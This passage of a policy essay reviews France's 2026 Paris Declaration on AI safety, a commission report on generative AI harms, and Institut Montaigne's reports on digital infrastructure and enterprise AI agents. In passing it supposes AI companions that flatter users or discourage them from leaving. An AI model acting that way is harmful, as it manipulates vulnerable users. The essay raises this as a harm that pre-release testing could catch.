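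The wording is softer in the full text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Developers commit to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing arrangements. Other passages are firmer. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to work under those authorities' oversight.

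Nine governments signed, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, but the United States and China did not. The nine companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Amazon, Google and Meta did not sign, though Rignell listed all three among the companies that had promised early access in 2023. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the call can't be enforced. This is legally correct, since a company that signed can still refuse a test it considers inappropriate. But publishing results in a common format would at least make a refusal easier to notice, and neither Rignell's centre nor INESIA had a duty to publish.

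A day later, an expert commission on generative AI and vulnerability presented a report that the minister for AI had requested in February. Two psychiatrists and an AI researcher led the work. According to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d'experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026), France has 33 million users of generative AI, and the commission held 55 hearings and made 18 recommendations. The commission proposed, among other things, that companies should have consumer generative AI assessed before they market it.

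This would extend advance testing to harms that Rignell had largely left outside his centre's remit. He wanted the centre to focus on the systems and their failures, and expected separate research institutes to study the effects on society. *Protéger sans empêcher*, by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, summarises the commission's findings, which include worries about people who hand over their thinking to chatbots, teenagers who become emotionally dependent on AI companions, and fake images that mostly target women. It also reports that 16 per cent of French people used generative AI to refine their choice in the last municipal elections.

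Testing for such harms differs from testing for cyberattacks. An evaluator can find out in a laboratory whether a model writes attack code, but dependence develops over months of use, during which a company may change the product several times. An assessment before release could check design choices, such as whether an AI companion flatters its user or discourages them from leaving, but it would have to continue after release to catch harms that develop with use. France also has limited freedom to require such assessments on its own. The AI Act sets common rules so that products can move freely between member states, and generally prevents national governments from adding their own restrictions on marketing AI. France would probably have to persuade the other member states to change European law.

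## The Paris summit and the move to infrastructure and business use

Institut Montaigne's first two AI notes were about making the most capable models safe, but the Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about other topics. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing by an American think tank, the biggest change from the earlier summits was the shift, reflected in the name, from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*, the official page, lists trust in AI as one of five themes, alongside public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

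The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to a Guardian report quoted in *13 February 2025*, a press review from the École normale supérieure de Lyon (Coste, 2025).

The investment pledges drew at least as much attention. France announced €109 billion for AI data centres and the EU announced €200 billion, according to Institut Montaigne's *Infrastructures numériques* (2025). Most of the French money was to come from private investors, and €50 billion of it was for a campus financed by the United Arab Emirates. The institute describes the combined total as more than €300 billion "invested", although the money had only been promised.

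There is little public record of what Institut Montaigne did around the summit, such as events it hosted or speakers it sent. Its documented response is the infrastructure report, published the following month.

### The March 2025 report on infrastructure

The report, which runs to more than 300 pages, argues that the summit's pledges are welcome but would not give France control of its digital infrastructure. Institut Montaigne's English summary, *Digital Infrastructures* (2025), calls data centres "only one link in the chain". A data centre near Paris can run on American chips, rent its capacity to an American cloud company and send data abroad through cables that the same company partly owns.

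The institute defines digital infrastructure as everything that stores, transmits or computes data, and looks for weaknesses along the whole chain:

| Link | Weakness | Main remedy | Cost given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google take most of the growth | A French or European alternative for six sensitive sectors | None |
| Computing power | American hardware, and far fewer AI chips in European hands | Six more supercomputers in France | €3 billion |
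| Data centres | European companies own under 5 per cent of the world's | Planned power connections and faster permits | None |
| 5G | Little use in industry | Cheaper advanced features and private networks | €735 million already allocated |
| Land cables | Sabotage, storms and fires | Bury the most critical points first | €6–17 billion to secure the cables, judged hard to afford |
| Submarine cables | Sabotage, and growing ownership by American platforms | Monitoring and satellite back-up | None |

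The other recommendations are to retrain network and data-processing engineers to understand both fields, and to simplify European rules while favouring European suppliers in public purchasing. The institute attributes 80 per cent of the growth in French public cloud spending in 2021 to the three American companies, but the shares it lists for them add up to 71 per cent.

The institute's main hope for a European lead is edge computing, which processes data close to where it is produced. In a factory, a local server can stop a machine as soon as a sensor detects a fault, while a distant cloud stores months of readings to predict the next breakdown. The institute argues that American and Chinese companies already dominate the cloud but do not yet dominate edge computing.

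The report's evidence for the size of the opportunity is weak. The forecast that edge computing would handle 75 per cent of the world's data by 2025 comes from a speech that a Linux Foundation executive gave in 2019. The institute repeated it in March 2025 without checking whether it had come true. The report's own details also make the market look less open. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had already installed hundreds of edge sites around the world, and Alibaba and Huawei had installed thousands in China. Nvidia had announced edge machines for $3,000, while French equivalents cost €15,000 to €40,000. Edge computing can still be useful, for example by helping a hospital keep its scans on its own premises, but that doesn't show that Europe can lead the industry.

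The institute also wants one large company to cover the whole chain, from sensors to cloud, for health, critical systems, aviation, mobility, space launchers and finance. It names firms that could supply the parts, including Orange, Bouygues and Dassault Systèmes, all members of the institute. A hospital that bought everything from this company would have a French supplier but might find it as hard to leave as Microsoft.

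The institute's most precise proposal is for exascale supercomputers, which do at least a billion billion operations per second. It estimates that Europe will need 15 of them by 2030 to hold a quarter of the world's computing power, and asks for a minimum of nine, including three already planned. The six new ones would cost an estimated €3 billion, or €500 million each, with European supercomputing funds paying half and public and private money covering the rest. The estimate per machine is lower than the €540 million the institute reports for Alice Recoque, the French supercomputer on which it is based, even though the institute says it has allowed for the changing cost of chips.

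The case for starting to build more machines at once is also weak. The institute concedes that precise needs will become clear only in one or two years. It also cites the Chinese model DeepSeek as proof that good design can greatly reduce the number of chips needed for training. Both points are reasons to order the machines in stages, though neither rules out building them.

**Power and permits** give the state its greatest influence over the investment announced at the summit. It cannot tell private investors whom their data centres should serve, but it can decide which projects get electricity and permission first. At the time, the grid operator connected projects in order of application, so speculators could reserve capacity for sites they did not intend to build. Legal appeals could add up to seven years. The institute claims that slow procedures had sent nearly €100 billion of investment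 to neighbouring countries. It proposes mapping priority zones nationally, using the 35 ready-to-build sites already announced, and sending legal challenges straight to the Conseil d'État, with no further appeal, as already happened with offshore wind farms.

These measures would cost little and could take effect quickly, but they would leave residents with fewer chances to object. The institute also proposes exempting some data centres from limits on building over open land. To give towns something in return, it proposes subsidising technology centres nearby.

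The report also takes a different view of regulation. In 2023 Rignell hoped that strict European rules would help careful French companies, but the 2025 report has a heading that calls excessive European obligations "self-sabotage". The two positions could be compatible, because Rignell was writing about general-purpose AI and the later complaint also covers telecoms and company reporting. Still, by 2025 the institute was presenting European rules mainly as a burden.

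### The June 2026 note on AI in companies

Fifteen months later, the institute turned from the infrastructure to the companies that use it. Charleyne Biondi, who also works at the credit-rating company Moody's, wrote Institut Montaigne's *IA en entreprise* (2026) with Marie-Pierre de Bailliencourt and Stephen Shibel. They set aside computing power and leading models, arguing that companies outside Europe already dominate both but that France can still influence how companies build AI into their work.

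They describe three pitfalls, each of which makes the next more likely. Suppose a wholesaler has barely tried AI (strategic delay) and loses a contract to a competitor that uses it well. Management panics and buys an AI assistant for every employee, but doesn't change how the company handles orders, approvals and deliveries (superficial integration). The company then lets its software supplier build agents that handle orders from start to finish, and profits rise. When the supplier doubles its price two years later, the wholesaler discovers that its working rules exist only inside the supplier's product (captive dependence).

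The institute considers captive dependence the most serious of the three because it looks like success. It also warns that staff may forget how to do the work they hand over and so lose the ability to notice mistakes. Each agent needs its own access to company systems. By one estimate in the note, companies that use agents have 144 such machine identities for every human one.

### Where control lies

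Biondi and her co-authors argue that people worry about the wrong dependence. An agent needs a model, but it also needs software that tells the model what to do and what the company's data mean. They divide this system into four layers:

- **The orchestrator** holds the steps of a task and the rules for stopping. For an invoice, it might compare the amount with the order and ask a manager to approve anything above €5,000.
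- **The context layer** holds the company's definitions and accumulated knowledge, such as which discounts to subtract when calculating net revenue.
- **The connectors** give the agent access to software and data. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that Anthropic created and then transferred to the Linux Foundation.
- **The model** reads the invoice and produces an answer.

The institute says security and governance rules should apply to all four layers and stay under the company's control. It calls the model the easiest layer to replace because a model keeps no memory of its own between requests. The wholesaler could switch models and keep its approval rules, but if it replaced the orchestrator, it might have to rebuild every agent.

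This useful distinction gives companies something practical to ask for in a contract, but being able to replace a model without losing data does not mean that an equally good one is available. In June 2026, the month the note came out, the United States limited foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. A French company with a portable orchestrator could connect another model, and it might hardly notice the difference when sorting invoices. If it was using the strongest model to find flaws in its software, the replacement might miss some of them. The company would also have to retest its agents, because models differ in how they follow instructions and in the mistakes they make.

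The limits therefore support the advice on portability but undermine the claim that models are interchangeable. A company can become dependent because switching suppliers is expensive, or because a foreign government can cut off something the company cannot replace. The note deals well with lock-in but gives little help with lost access, which depends on the models and computing power it sets aside.

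### The evidence for the diagnosis

The institute opens the note by reporting that AI adoption among French companies rose from 33 to 40 per cent in a year, but that 95 per cent of projects had produced no measurable gain. It concludes from these figures that France's main problem is the quality of adoption.

The adoption figure comes from a survey by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the consultancy Strand Partners. AWS has an interest in making companies feel that they are falling behind, and the note also uses the survey to show that France is below a European average of 54 per cent. The measured adoption rate depends heavily on who answers and what counts as using AI. Insee, the national statistics office, found that only 10 per cent of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2024. The rise is plausible, but if Insee's figure is closer to the truth, most French companies are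 still in strategic delay, which the note treats as the least important pitfall.

The 95 per cent comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 study by Project NANDA, a group at MIT. The researchers reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences, so their sample of companies was not random. For specialised tools, they counted success only when users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool whose effects nobody had tracked would count as a failure. The group develops architecture for networks of AI agents, which gives it a reason to find existing tools inadequate.

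Institut Montaigne handles the study carelessly. It dates the survey to early 2026, after the study came out, and applies the 95 per cent failure rate to projects in one passage and to organisations in another. A company with one great success and 19 failures has a project failure rate of 95 per cent, but it may still be very pleased with its investment. The study suggests that many early projects disappointed, but it cannot show that poor organisation was the cause. The foreword gives no source alongside its claim that companies which redesign their work gain five to ten times more value.

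The choice of interviewees adds to the problem. Of the 46 people thanked in the note, 45 worked for organisations on the institute's own membership list, including four each from SAP and Accenture and two from Amazon. None of the 46 came from a trade union, a university, a ministry or the three European companies that the note promotes. The note also includes boxes presenting the "vision" of SAP and IBM. The SAP box describes the company's approach as protecting customers' autonomy, although companies find SAP's business software hard to switch away from.

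The diagnosis may still be right. Suppliers know a lot about why projects fail, and a warning against captive dependence hardly serves the interests of Amazon or Microsoft. But the interviewees were likely to agree that companies need deeper and more expensive projects, and unlikely to say that a cheap assistant is enough for many small firms.

### The seven recommendations

Three recommendations are for company leaders. Leaders should choose which parts of the business to redesign by considering the value at stake, how feasible the change is and how much harm a wrong decision could do. They should start with easy, repetitive tasks and leave critical ones until last. Senior management should also decide what agents may do and who answers for them, since watching an agent on a dashboard doesn't settle either question. Middle managers would delegate to agents and check their work, and staff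 would learn during real projects instead of on courses beforehand. The advice is sensible, though much of it would apply to any large software project.

The other four recommendations are for the state.

Under the institute's proposal, every public contract for AI would have to set out governance rules and let the buyer change suppliers, export its data and its agents' logic, and audit the agents' decisions. Ministers would issue an instruction, and the state purchasing department would write standard clauses. The institute says this needs no extra budget, but suppliers may charge more for portability, and it concedes elsewhere in the note that few can yet guarantee complete freedom to leave. It also overstates what it knows about the state's buying power. In a footnote, it equates public purchasing of about €100 billion with 8 per cent of GDP, which would be more than €220 billion, and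 it gives no figure for purchases of AI.

**Shared data and methods.** The state would publish dictionaries that define its data for AI agents, so that a small health company could build on official definitions instead of writing its own. It would also share tested rules, such as when a payment needs human approval. The government's digital department laid the groundwork in February 2026, when it opened more than 74,000 public datasets to AI agents through a Model Context Protocol server. Sharing data and methods may be the best value of the four, since the state needs the same definitions for its own agents.

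Under the proposed tax credit, companies could deduct part of what they spend on organising data for AI agents, redesigning critical processes, governing agents and training staff. The suggested rates are 35 per cent for small and medium-sized companies, 25 per cent for mid-sized ones and 15 per cent for large ones above a certain ceiling. A small company that spent €200,000 would get €70,000 back. The institute estimates the cost at €200–400 million a year for the first two years and €400–800 million after that, compared with about €6.6 billion for the existing research tax credit.

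The institute prefers a tax credit to grants because officials could not examine tens of thousands of applications. The Cour des comptes audit of November 2025 gives this preference some support. Spending on the national AI strategy was slow, totaling only about €385 million in two and a half years. At full size, the tax credit would cost more than that every year.

But the institute then reintroduces the bottleneck. To qualify, a company would have to show that it could export its agents' logic and change suppliers without rebuilding everything, and Bpifrance, the public investment bank, would help certify this. These checks could make the scheme as slow as the programmes the auditors criticised, but without them public money could pay for the captive systems the note warns against. A simpler credit for a short list of approved standards might work better.

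The credit could also pay companies for what they would have done anyway. The institute acknowledges this and proposes an independent review after 24 months, but it expects each project to take 18 to 24 months, so few would be complete by then. Consultancies would gain in any case, because the credit would cover certified outside help.

The institute and the auditors also agree that training is a weakness, but the auditors criticized courses, while Biondi and her co-authors focus on people already at work. They argue that employees trained before a project begins are more likely to earn certificates than gain skills. Even if they are right about employees, companies will still need graduates who understand the technology.

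The last recommendation is to support European agent platforms by prioritising orchestrators and context software in public AI funding, alongside existing support for models. ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, would certify agent platforms for security and portability, and public buyers could then require the certificate. The institute names three companies that could benefit. Dust, from Paris, has raised $61.5 million and claims more than 3,000 client organisations. The Berlin company n8n reached a valuation of $5.2 billion in May 2026 after an investment by SAP. Prisme.ai, based in Paris and Toulouse, has about 30 clients, including Crédit Agricole and EDF.

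The note says that all three have competitive technology but lack Microsoft's money and sales network. Microsoft spends more than $32 billion a year on research and development, and its office software has about 400 million users. Public contracts could help with sales. Independence is harder to secure, because the American investment firm Sequoia has backed both Dust and n8n, and Nvidia's investment arm has backed n8n. If an American company bought one of them, its customers' best protection would be the right to take their agents' logic elsewhere.
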